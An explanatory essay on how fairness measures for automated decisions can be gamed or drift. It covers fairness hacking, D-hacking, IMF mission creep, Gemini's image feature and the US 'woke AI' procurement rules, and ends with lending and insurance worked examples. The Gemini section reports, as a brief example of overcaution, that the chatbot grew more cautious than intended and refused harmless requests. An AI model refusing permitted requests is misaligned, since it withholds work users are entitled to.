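To demonstrate the first type, Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people and gave each of them 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. They built no bias into their hypothetical algorithm, which was right about 75 percent of the time. Some attributes still showed large gaps by chance. At the usual 5 percent significance level, we would expect about 50 of 1,000 meaningless attributes to appear significant. A critic could cite one of these as proof of bias, and a defender could cite an attribute with no gap as proof of fairness.

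For the second type, they used one attribute and twelve measures, and made the algorithm 70 percentage points less accurate for one group. Several measures showed a significant bias, but three did not, including statistical parity (also called demographic parity). Demographic parity can miss such a large difference. Suppose half of each group is actually positive, and the algorithm classifies 95 percent of one group correctly but only 25 percent of the other. If its errors fall evenly on positives and negatives, it still selects half of each group.

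Meding and Hagendorff then used real data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health care use and spending. They trained a model to predict how much care patients would use, and examined 134 yes-or-no attributes. For race, four of twelve measures indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. For widowhood, two indicated bias against widowed people and ten indicated bias against everyone else. Which group a model is accused of being biased against can therefore depend on the measure, but this does not mean that the four measures cancel out the eight. Meding and Hagendorff cite earlier work that found strong correlations between fairness measures, so several of the twelve may reflect much the same thing.

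They also calculated a confidence interval for each racial gap, which is the range of sizes that are plausible given the data. If an interval includes zero, the gap is not statistically significant. The corrected intervals account for the 134 attributes tested by using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests.

| Measure | Gap | Uncorrected interval | Corrected interval |
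|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1% | −23.8% to −0.3% | −33.4% to 9.3% |
| Error rate | −6.4% | −10.1% to −2.7% | −13.1% to 0.4% |
| Statistical parity | −8.4% | −11.8% to −5.0% | −14.6% to −2.2% |

All three racial gaps are significant before the correction, but only the gap in statistical parity is significant after it. Meding and Hagendorff recommend such corrections as a protection against fairness hacking, and they do guard against false accusations based on chance. But a designer can also use them to hide a real gap, by testing race alongside 133 attributes that nobody is worried about and then correcting for all of them.

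Meding and Hagendorff showed that fairness hacking is possible, and on ordinary data. They did not measure how often companies do it.

### Changing the test instead of the measure

A designer can get a better fairness score without changing the measure or the model. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) built 61,440 models that predict from American census data who has public health insurance. They scored each model by the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between racial groups in true positive and false positive rates. It ranges from 0, meaning no gap, to 1, the largest possible gap. They evaluated every model in 28 ways, varying, for example, whether they compared each racial group separately or combined all minorities into one group, whether they dropped small groups, and whether they tested only on people from Los Angeles.

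For 94.5 percent of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. Simson and colleagues examined two models that scored 1.0 and 0.64 under their standard evaluation and found that both could score a perfect 0 under another.

Very small groups probably explain part of this spread. The two smallest racial groups made up only 0.33 percent of the training data, and when the score is the largest gap between any two groups, a handful of people can determine it. The same thing happened in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, where one model scored 1.0 on COMPAS data that included just one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people lowered its score to 0.30. Dropping such groups can make a measurement more reliable, but it can also hide the people the system treats worst.

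### D-hacking

Discrimination hacking, or D-hacking, means selecting a model because it happens to look fair on a particular sample of data. The model is then less fair when the designer uses it on other people. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) coined the term in *D-Hacking* and say that D-hacking can happen "inadvertently or deliberately".

They trained four types of model to select men and women at equal rates, and repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into a training set and a test set. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression, a common statistical method, was the least fair type on average. Its selection rates for men and women differed by 20 percentage points, about twice the gap for any other type. But on its best division, the gap was only 6.7 points, smaller than that of any other type on the same division. A lender that reported only this test could present the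 least fair type as the fairest. On a German credit dataset, logistic regression had an average gap of 9.2 points and a smallest gap of 0.8. The averages for all four types were within about a point of one another on that dataset, so ranking the types by average gap means less.

Searching among models produces flattering results even if every model is equally unfair. Suppose ten models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each test has a typical random error (standard deviation) of 3 points. If the errors are independent and follow a normal bell curve, the lowest of the ten measured gaps will average about 5.4 points. A team that picks the model with the lowest gap and reports that figure will overstate its success, even if it doesn't mean to mislead anyone.

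Moving to a different population can cause a similar problem. When Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested logistic regression in the county that contains Boston, the gap was 8.7 points. In a more rural part of greater Boston, it was 30.6 points. A designer might not foresee this, or might choose the test area expecting a good result there. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) discusses D-hacking and notes that a requirement to report fairness improvements on training data could lead to manipulation.

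### What makes a change arbitrary?

Wu and colleagues fear that designers will use broad definitions to justify "arbitrary" changes, but they don't define the word. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman consider three meanings: a decision may be unpredictable, unconstrained by rules set in advance, or unreasonable. They settle on a version of the third, in which a decision is arbitrary if the decision-maker has adopted a method that, on the evidence, serves the decision-maker's aims poorly. For example, a lender seeking profit acts arbitrarily if it has good reason to think its method will reject many profitable borrowers.

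In this sense, the designer who sells ankle monitors did nothing arbitrary, because lowering the cut-off served its aims well. Wu and colleagues' worry is closer to another meaning of "arbitrary", a decision unconstrained by rules. Creel and Hellman mostly set that meaning aside because an algorithm follows rules. But people decide when to change those rules, and a broad definition of unfairness puts few limits on them. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes how, with such inconsistency, people may receive different decisions simply because they go through the process at different times. In the example, a low-risk defendant from Group B might have to wear a monitor in one year and not in the next.

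Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone is a separate question. Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated one usually does not. A rejected borrower would have to claim that the lender owed it to him to pursue its own profits efficiently, and they see no reason to believe in such a duty. They allow for some special cases:

- The decision-maker has promised to use certain criteria, or has invited people to rely on them. Here the wrong is the broken promise or the misplaced reliance, and Creel and Hellman are unsure that reliance alone is usually enough.
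- The context creates a duty to be accurate, as criminal justice does.
- The decision-maker acts for a bad reason, such as racial prejudice. Demanding a rational explanation can help to expose such reasons.
- Many organisations use the same system, or systems trained on the same data, so that one quirk can shut a person out of jobs or loans everywhere. Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot supply. They add that it can persist even if the system satisfies the standard fairness measures.

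*When is automated decision making legitimate?* takes the stricter view that when the stakes are high enough, even private companies owe people some justification for how they decide, out of respect for their interests. On this view, a lender that chose borrowers by the colour of their shoes would wrong the people it rejected, even if they could go to another lender.

The designer in the ankle-monitor case did wrong on either view. Designers of criminal justice tools have a duty of accuracy, and this one caused 140 more people to be monitored for no good reason. It also gave fairness as its reason when its real reason was sales. It would be harder to prove that it broke a promise, because a designer that promises only "fairness" can point to some measure of fairness that it met.

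### Deliberate abuse and honest drift

The same changes could happen without bad intentions. Suppose one team lowers the cut-off for Group B because defendants in Group A complain about their higher false positive rate. Two years later, new staff hear that flags in Group B are unreliable, and they raise the cut-off again. Each team fixes the problem it hears about and reports the measure that prompted the work. Both teams work openly, but nobody checks either change against the purpose for which officials approved the tool.

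Research on how designers work makes this kind of drift plausible. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, the way people express their goals affects which fairness measures they choose. Simson and colleagues point out that designers make many choices without considering the alternatives, such as transforming income figures a certain way because that is common practice. They use a term from statistics, the "garden of forking paths", to describe how such choices lead to different results.

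Unlike drift, deliberate abuse involves searching for a favourable result and hiding the unfavourable ones. Punishment might deter abuse, but it would do little about drift, because a team that believes in each of its changes has no reason to fear punishment. Committing to a measure in advance would constrain both.

It is often hard to tell which of the two has occurred. Meding and Hagendorff call the COMPAS dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but say they cannot assert that either ProPublica or Northpointe did it on purpose. Each may have sincerely believed its own measure was right. P-hacking can be similarly hard to detect. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that simple forms of selective reporting can produce exactly the same pattern of published results as honest reporting of larger effects. Some other forms leave a trace, but finding it takes a large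 collection of results, and a designer may publish only one or two. An auditor who reads that a designer cut the gap in false positive rates from 22.5 points to 5 cannot tell from those numbers whether the designer looked at one measure or twelve.

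## Does mission creep happen in automated decision systems?

The designer who sells ankle monitors is an invented example, and Wu and colleagues give no real case of an organisation drifting like this. They borrow the idea of mission creep from political science, where people have mostly applied it to armies and international institutions.

### Mission creep at the IMF

American journalists popularised the phrase "mission creep" in 1993, during the military intervention in Somalia, where a mission to protect food deliveries turned into a hunt for a militia leader. Critics of international lenders later used it too. Jessica Einhorn published an article on the World Bank's mission creep in 2001. Babb and Buira (2004) studied the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that are struggling to pay what they owe abroad, in *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological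 Perspective*. Buira was not a neutral observer, because he worked for the secretariat of the G24, a group of developing countries.

The IMF's founding 1944 Articles of Agreement did not provide for conditions on loans. The Fund began to impose them in the 1950s, at first to limit government deficits and credit. From the 1980s it added "structural" conditions, such as selling state companies and opening markets to trade. Peru's 1954 loan agreement was two pages long and contained no explicit conditions for continued payment. Its 1993 agreement was thirteen pages long and covered trade, privatisation and labour law. The average programme had 2 formal structural conditions in 1987 and 16 in 1997, though the number fell to 12 by 1999.

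The Fund justified the structural conditions by arguing that its mandate included economic growth. Its Articles do list "high levels of employment and real income" among its aims. But justifying privatisation by that aim also requires assuming that free markets are always the best route to growth, which Babb and Buira considered contestable. Joseph Gold, who had long directed the Fund's legal department, denied that the aim gave the Fund jurisdiction over growth. Although the Fund used growth to justify its conditions, it did not include growth among the targets that borrowers had to meet, and studies that Babb and Buira cite found that IMF programmes did not increase it.

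The new conditions also gave the Fund's staff more discretion. Staff could easily check whether a government had met a quarterly deficit target, but not whether it had gone a quarter of the way towards privatising a company. Loans came to depend more on staff reviews, waivers for missed targets, and steps a government had to take before it could borrow. In 2001 the Fund's policy department admitted it was unclear how many missed structural benchmarks would put a loan at risk.

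More specific wording caused the Fund more trouble. The Articles expressly let countries control capital flows across their borders. The American government wanted the Fund to make borrowers remove those controls, so it pressed for an amendment. Jacques Polak, who had devised the Fund's original approach to lending, opposed the change and pointed out that promoting capital flows was not among the Fund's listed purposes. The text gave opponents something to cite, though it did not stop the Fund from promoting the policy.

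### Function creep

In technology, mission creep is called function creep. Hundreds of publications use the term every year, but the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops says in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as a change in a system's "proper activity" that transforms the system without people noticing and is therefore contestable.

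Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* gives the example of an employer that installs a system to control who enters its grounds, then uses it to record attendance, and later to check whether workers are wearing face masks. Each new use seems a small extension of the one before, but together they turn an entry system into a way of supervising staff. The change is contestable because people can disagree about whether supervision was ever part of the system's proper activity.

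To settle a disagreement about whether mission creep has occurred, people need to know what the system was for. European data protection law requires organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". But Kornweitz points out that police and intelligence agencies have broad mandates that let them override this limit in the name of national security, so the police may be able to obtain data from immigration services.

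Koops recommends that organisations regularly assess what a system is doing and, if its function has changed, argue that the change fits what the system is supposed to do. Kornweitz doubts that this is enough. He argues that organisations build these systems to be repurposed, so creep is normal, and that powerful interests decide what counts as the proper purpose. His argument is a good reason to ask who wrote the purpose down, but the purpose should still be written so that a reviewer has something to compare the new use with.

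### Three kinds of drift

These examples involve different changes, and not all of them bear on definitions of unfairness.

- **New uses:** an organisation uses a system for another purpose, as the employer did with its gates.
- **Widened meaning:** the purpose stays the same, but the organisation counts more and more things as unfair. A lender might start with gaps in approval rates, then add gaps in loan size, and then count any result that a customer dislikes.
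- **Overextended remedies:** an organisation applies a correction where the reason for it does not hold. Wu and colleagues give the example of college admissions. A Southern college that discriminated against Black students until the 1970s should not, they argue, use the same model as a historically Black college.

The argument for tailored definitions predicts that meanings will widen and remedies will be overextended, because a loose idea of unfairness makes both easier to defend, but it does not predict new uses of a system. The employer did not need a theory of fairness to start recording attendance. A precise definition of unfairness would not have stopped it, although a precise statement of purpose might have. Function creep is mainly about new uses, so the large literature on it supports the argument less than one might expect.

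Mission creep happens when a definition of unfairness expands by small steps and nobody decides whether the project should take on the larger task. It is not mission creep when a lender discovers a harm it had overlooked and openly widens its definition to cover it.

### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google began letting its Gemini chatbot create images of people. Within about three weeks, it had switched the feature off. Google's explanation, given in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), was that it wanted the feature to "work well for everyone" and had tuned it to show "a range of people" when someone asked for, say, a picture of football players.

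Many large image datasets contain mostly white people or repeat a single type of image, such as male doctors, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). The tuning was meant to correct for that skew by showing a range of people when a user asks for a doctor and specifies nothing else.

The reason does not apply to a request for the American Founding Fathers, whose appearance is documented. Gemini still produced images of Black Founding Fathers, a female Pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Raghavan wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, he wrote that over time the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Michigan Public reported that it often did not fulfill requests for images of white people.

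No official body had to approve the feature or hear complaints about it. Users contested it by posting the images on social media, where conservative commentators and others accused Google of bias against white people. After the pause, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had "shown bias" and promised new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing. This informal pressure worked quickly because anyone could see what was wrong with a single image. If a lender took a fairness correction too far, a rejected applicant would see only the rejection.

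Gemini is a clear example of an overextended remedy, in which Google scoped a reasonable goal badly, but it is a poor example of mission creep. Google tuned the feature while building it, so the historical errors did not come from a gradual drift from the project's purpose. The model did grow more cautious over time, but Google says it did not intend this. Gemini was also generating images, not making decisions about people. Neither account suggests that Google was using diversity as cover for some other aim.

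A tailored definition might well have helped. In his explanation, Raghavan distinguished requests that don't specify the kind of person from those that specify a group or a historical setting. If Google had written down that distinction before the launch, set a target for the first kind of request and banned altering historical figures, its testers would have known which prompts to try. They could not have derived a particular test from "Work well for everyone." The model might still have broken even a precise rule, and Google would have had to run the tests to find out.

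### The order on "woke AI"

The following year, the Gemini images became a reason for a much broader rule. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models (the software behind chatbots) whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quoted the president as saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

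The order cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Its account of DEI goes beyond false images to include the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Anyone can check a picture of a Founding Father against the historical record, but whether an answer that draws on the idea of systemic racism is biased depends on the question and on the reader's beliefs about American society. The president widened a complaint about accuracy to include ideology, but he did so openly and in a single document, so it was not mission creep.

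Some of the looseness was deliberate. The order instructed the White House budget office not to be too prescriptive and to leave vendors room for different technical approaches. It also let vendors meet part of the neutrality principle through disclosure, such as by showing agencies the standing instructions they give a model.

The budget office's guidance did not make "neutral" much more precise. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request documents about each model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political topics. But the guidance does not specify which test to use or how large a difference between the answers would count as bias.

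The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. The wording changed at each stage.

| Date | Document | Wording on neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive order | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| December 2025 | Budget office guidance | The same principle, without "such as DEI" |
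| March 2026 | First GSA draft | DEI named again as an "ideological dogma" |
| Autumn 2026 | GSA clause as issued | Government may evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content" |

Vendors and advocacy groups contested the clause in two rounds of public comment. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the first draft allowed the government to suspend a system until the vendor had resolved any problems to the government's satisfaction. The June draft, described in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), added written notice and time to fix a fault before the government could end a contract for cause. It also capped what a vendor might owe for removing the system.

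Companies were still unhappy in August, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), which reported on more than 75 comments. A trade association wrote that contractors could not generally guarantee a model's neutrality, and some comments objected to vague terms, including "unbiased AI principles". The GSA removed that term from most of the clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The clause instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported mixed reactions. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still pressure a vendor by reading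 the clause broadly, but had less opportunity to do so than before.

The government's discretion shrank between the first draft and the final clause, the opposite of mission creep, because outsiders could object to particular words before they took effect. Some discretion remains in the Pentagon's own guidance on the order, issued the day after the clause became mandatory. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance makes compliance mandatory but lets each part of the department tailor the contract language to the context and risk of a purchase.

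Members of the public have had much less influence than vendors. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Merve Hickok, whose organisation campaigns on AI policy, writes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) that under the budget office's guidance, vendors evaluate their own models, and user complaints generally go to the vendor, which decides what to do about them. Her organisation and others told the budget office that Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, violated the order by producing conspiratorial and inflammatory content. In March 2026 she wrote that the administration was nonetheless expanding its use of Grok.

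Some critics fear that officials will use "neutrality" as a pretext for favouring vendors whose politics they like. The Grok complaint would support that fear if agencies had punished a comparable model with different politics. But according to Hickok, who was a party to the complaint, the administration had not imposed the promised penalties, even when it received a complaint. The order's title names its political target, so it is hard to call that target a hidden motive. Neither this case nor Gemini shows a designer using a loose idea of fairness to disguise another aim, though both show that loose wording can leave people unsure what a system must do.

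### Incentives and oversight

Perhaps organisations drift because they have reasons to and nobody stops them, regardless of their definitions. Babb and Buira largely take this view of the IMF. They concluded that the Fund added conditions mainly because of pressure from the US Treasury, which they called "mission push", and less because its resources were shrinking relative to world trade or because economists had come to favour free markets. Their evidence included the Fund's continued promotion of free capital flows after many economists had begun to question them, and its work against terrorist financing, about which its staff had little expertise. On this account, "growth" was a convenient justification, and the Treasury might have found another without it.

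The Fund's attempts to restrain itself seem to support them. Guidelines adopted in 1979 called for as few conditions as possible, yet the number grew rapidly over the following decade. New guidelines in 2002 again recommended restraint, but Turkey's loan the next year came with 38 actions to complete in advance and 42 structural benchmarks.

But the limit in the 1979 guidelines, "as few as possible", was vague, and staff had little obligation to follow it. The guidelines' failure shows that a vague limit without enforcement did not work. We can't tell from this whether a numerical limit would have worked, or whether the Fund's executive board would have enforced one against the wishes of its most powerful member.

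Weak oversight also explains much of what Hickok describes. Even if the budget office had limited how much a model's answers to paired political prompts could differ, a vendor testing its own model could have chosen prompts that produced a small difference. An agency that wanted to keep the model could also have ignored a result above the limit.

Still, wording made some difference in both histories. The American government sought an amendment because of the provision on capital controls, while the Fund could add privatisation by reinterpreting an existing aim. Companies with money at stake fought over the wording of the GSA clause, which suggests they expected it to affect how officials would treat them. It is too early to know whether they were right.

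Incentives and loose wording can also work together. Babb and Buira argue that as the Fund's mission expanded, its staff relied less on rules, which meant its most powerful members could push for further expansion. They therefore argue that the Fund should impose only conditions it can assess objectively, and that the countries living under those conditions should have more say in its decisions.

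## What must a tailored definition state?

A lender that promises to keep two groups' false negative rates within five percentage points of each other has named a harm, the groups, a measure and a limit. A definition must state several more things, because the lender could keep this promise by refusing everyone, which would make both rates 100 percent. It could also test itself only on the people it approved, since those are the only applicants whose repayments it can see. Both rates would then be zero, because it refused none of them.

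Medicine went through a similar process with informed consent, as the Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) explains. Specialists turned a general commitment to respect people's autonomy into three conditions: doctors and researchers must disclose the relevant facts, the person must understand them, and the person must choose freely. Hospital committees and professional bodies then had to decide what to disclose and how much understanding is enough. Their answers differ between emergency medicine and ordinary clinical practice, and these groups are still refining them decades later.

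Wu and colleagues' formula and the research on measurement suggest that a definition of unfairness should have at least ten parts, though Wu and colleagues do not give a complete list.

| Part | An invented lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Decision and population | Whether to approve a personal loan, for everyone who applies in a calendar year |
| Harm | Refusing people who would have repaid |
| Groups | Groups A and B, as applicants describe themselves |
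| Measure | False negative rate: people refused who would have repaid, divided by all who would have repaid |
| Data and label | "Repaid" means never more than 90 days late. The lender approves a random tenth of the people it would otherwise refuse, to learn how many repay |
| Costs of the two errors | One wrongful refusal counts as much as five wrongful approvals |
| Tolerance | 5 percentage points in either direction |
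| Adjustments allowed | More data, new inputs or a new model, but the same cut-off for both groups |
| Reason | The lender long had no branches where most of Group B live, so it has few records of them and predicts their repayment less accurately |
| Revision | Every year, or sooner if repayment rates change sharply |

The decision and population affect which remedies are possible. A lender could approve everyone if it were willing to bear the losses, but a hospital programme with 500 places cannot admit 5,000 patients, so giving a place to one patient denies it to another. The population also determines whom the measure leaves out. A false negative rate calculated only from applicants would omit anyone in Group B whom the lender's staff had discouraged from applying.

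Sorting people into groups can introduce errors too. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends that people report their own race or gender where possible, and warns that inferring these from other data is likely to cause harm, even when designers mean well.

### Does the label match the harm?

The label is the recorded outcome that a designer treats as the truth. It usually stands in for something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach call the unobservable thing a construct and the method of inferring it from data a measurement model. They argue that many of the harms researchers attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and the measurement model.

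A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted what patients would cost, not how ill they would be. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

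A precise fairness measure might not have exposed this problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*, models that used the cost label predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs in each group could have found nothing wrong. The designer might have published an exact definition and met it while still sending help to the wrong people.

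Jacobs and Wallach describe tests to catch such mismatches before anyone uses a system. One test is for reliability, which means that repeated measurements of the same thing should give similar results. They cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

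The other tests concern validity, or whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it, and the health-cost label had trouble with at least four:

- **Content validity:** the label should capture the whole construct and nothing else. Costs reflect access to care as well as health.
- **Discriminant validity:** the label should not pick up some other construct. Only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average, which suggests that the label was partly measuring the effects of racial inequality.
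- **Predictive validity:** the label should predict related facts that designers did not use to build it. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.
- **Consequential validity:** using the measurement should not undermine values that people want to uphold. Here it widened an existing gap in care.

The remaining three aspects are whether the results look plausible (face validity), whether they agree with established measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and whether they support well-founded hypotheses about it (hypothesis validity). Agreement with other measures can be misleading. For example, a reoffending score based on arrests will probably agree with other scores based on arrests, even if all of them reflect where the police patrol.

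The invented lender's label could fail in the same way. Suppose its clerks quietly give men a few more weeks to pay, so that women who pay on the same day as men are recorded as late. The lender's false negative rate covers only people recorded as good borrowers. It would therefore leave out some women who deserved a loan, and refusing them would not count as an error. The lender could equalise its false negative rates for men and women and still treat women worse.

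Designers often have several labels to choose from, so a definition should say which ones they considered and why they chose one of them. The study of health care datasets compared active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs as labels. Its method could identify the least biased label from a sample of only 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data, with equal numbers of each race. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a company that uses past salary to measure an employee's quality, and so carries existing pay gaps between men and women, and between races, into its new decisions.

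### Choosing the measure

A designer also needs a moral reason for using one fairness measure instead of another. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) show how this reason depends on why two groups get different results and on how a decision affects the people subject to it. They build on a framework by Hertweck and colleagues that covers only the causes of the different results.

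| Why the groups' results differ | What else must be true | Measure this could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust circumstances held one group back | Both groups began with equal potential, and everyone selected benefits | Demographic parity |
| The records understate one group's qualities | The groups are equally qualified in reality | Demographic parity |
| The model predicts less accurately for one group | The records are accurate | Equalized odds |

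Job interviews can meet the conditions in the first row. If every candidate is good enough to benefit from an interview, and one group has weaker CVs only because its members went to worse schools, an employer has some reason to interview the same share of each group.

The same reasoning fails for a medical test, because treatment, unlike an interview, helps only people who would otherwise become ill. Suppose poor nutrition, caused by past injustice, means that 20 percent of Group A will develop a deadly disease, against 10 percent of Group B. Doctors can prevent the disease with a drug that has severe side effects. Under demographic parity, they might treat 15 percent of each group. Even with a perfect test, a quarter of the people in Group A who need the drug would go without it, while 5 percent of Group B would take it without needing it. The policy would be meant to make up for the past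 injustice, but it would leave the people harmed by that injustice sicker.

In the second row, the problem is in the records. Weerts and colleagues therefore rule out measures based on error rates, because a designer would have to calculate them from those records. The designer must instead make an explicit assumption about what accurate records would show.

The invented lender's reason belongs in the third row. The lender predicts less accurately for Group B because it has few records of that group, which supports comparing error rates. It compares only false negative rates because the harm it has named is refusing good borrowers. But if the groups also repay at different rates, that difference alone can produce a gap in false negative rates that better records would not remove. This is a reason to allow some tolerance instead of requiring exact equality.

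### A measure for insurance

Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, work out a measure for one kind of business, private insurance. Let D be the premium a customer pays, Y the customer's claims over the year and A the customer's group. They propose a criterion called sufficiency:

E(Y | D = d, A = 0) = E(Y | D = d, A = 1)

People who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whichever group they belong to. This criterion is the insurance counterpart of predictive parity. Suppose, among drivers who pay $800 a year, women average $400 in claims and men average $800. The men get twice as much cover for the same premium. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who sells men twice as much bread as women for the same price.

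They reject demographic parity, which here means equal average premiums. If women's expected claims averaged $400 and men's $800, an insurer with equal numbers of each might charge everyone $600. Each woman would then pay $200 to subsidise men, and women who could buy cheaper cover elsewhere would leave. They also reject equalized odds, which would compare the premiums of people who turned out to have the same claims. But customers buy insurance so that the unlucky and the lucky share the costs, so a driver's claims this year are the wrong basis for judging what the driver should have paid, except as evidence of future risk.

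The insurance industry has traditionally favoured actuarial fairness, under which each person pays a premium equal to their own risk. Baumann and Loi argue that nobody can test this, because an insurer sees only whether a person had an accident, not how likely it was. An insurer can estimate the risk of 40-year-olds or of women, but the two estimates will differ, and a 40-year-old woman belongs to both groups. But anyone with the data can compare the average claims of two large groups who pay the same premium. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the insurer has failed the test. A pass is weaker evidence, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

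Sufficiency has other limits. An insurer could still pass if it overcharged some women and undercharged others by amounts that cancelled out, or if it charged both groups far more than their claims justify. The argument also holds only if low-risk customers have no duty to subsidise high-risk ones. Many countries impose that duty in health insurance by making healthy people help to pay for the sick, so no single measure suits every problem, even within insurance.

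Baumann has since used the criterion to audit insurance products in Switzerland, according to his thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. The thesis also generalises the method into four questions. What benefit or harm does the decision bring to people? Which groups should the designer compare? What, if anything, justifies a difference between them? Should the benefits be equal, or follow another pattern, such as priority for the worst off?

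### Repairing the formula

Wu and colleagues propose a formula for setting up a system once a designer has chosen to compare false negative rates:

Minimise Σ α × FNRᵢ × Wᵢ, subject to |FNRᵢ − FNRⱼ| ≤ τ for every pair of groups i and j

Here Wᵢ is group i's share of the population, α is the penalty for a false negative and τ is again the tolerance. The designer looks for the system with the fewest false negatives among those whose false negative rates are close enough between groups. Wu and colleagues see two advantages over requiring equal rates. The designer can widen τ until a solution exists, and the looser constraint can make the system more accurate.

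As written, the formula has a trivial solution, which is to approve everyone. The lender would then refuse no good borrowers, so every false negative rate would be zero, and so would every gap. In criminal justice, the corresponding solution is to label every defendant high risk. The formula leaves out the cost of false positives, β. Wu and colleagues include β in an earlier version with equal rates, and they define it again beneath the new formula, so they may have meant to keep it. With β restored, and with people counted instead of rates, the formula becomes:

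Minimise α × (good borrowers refused) + β × (bad borrowers approved), subject to |FNRᵢ − FNRⱼ| ≤ τ

Wu and colleagues also appear to reverse the weights in their credit card example. They argue that giving credit to people who cannot repay does less social harm than withholding it from people who deserve it. If so, α should be much larger than β. But they write that α/β is far below 0.1, which would make a wrongful refusal less than a tenth as serious as a wrongful approval. The ratio would be right if "positive" meant that a borrower will default, because a false negative would then be a bad loan. But a formula that counts only false negatives would then ignore the wrongful refusals that worry them most. Elsewhere they treat a wrongful refusal as a false negative, so the ratio is probably inverted.

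Their equation for the false negative rate has a similar slip. It gives the share of actual negatives that the model fails to label negative, which is the false positive rate, but the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear. This supports their advice to state a definition in both mathematics and ordinary language, since readers can check each version against the other.

A definition's wording can also be ambiguous. Wu and colleagues illustrate the tolerance with a rule that predicted reoffending rates should not differ "by 5 percent" between racial groups. This rule compares the share of each group that the model flags, not how often the model makes errors. It doesn't specify whether "5 percent" means five percentage points or a twentieth of the rate, which would be only one percentage point if the rate were 20 percent.

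### Two lending policies

Suppose the invented lender has 1,000 applicants in each group. In Group A, 600 would repay, and in Group B, 400 would. The lender can use one of two models or approve everyone.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused, Group A | 60 (10%) | 72 (12%) | 0 |
| Good borrowers refused, Group B | 72 (18%) | 60 (15%) | 0 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 8 points | 3 points | 0 points |
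| Bad borrowers approved | 170 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total cost if α = 5 and β = 1 | 830 | 860 | 1,000 |
| Total cost if α = 10 and β = 1 | 1,490 | 1,520 | 1,000 |

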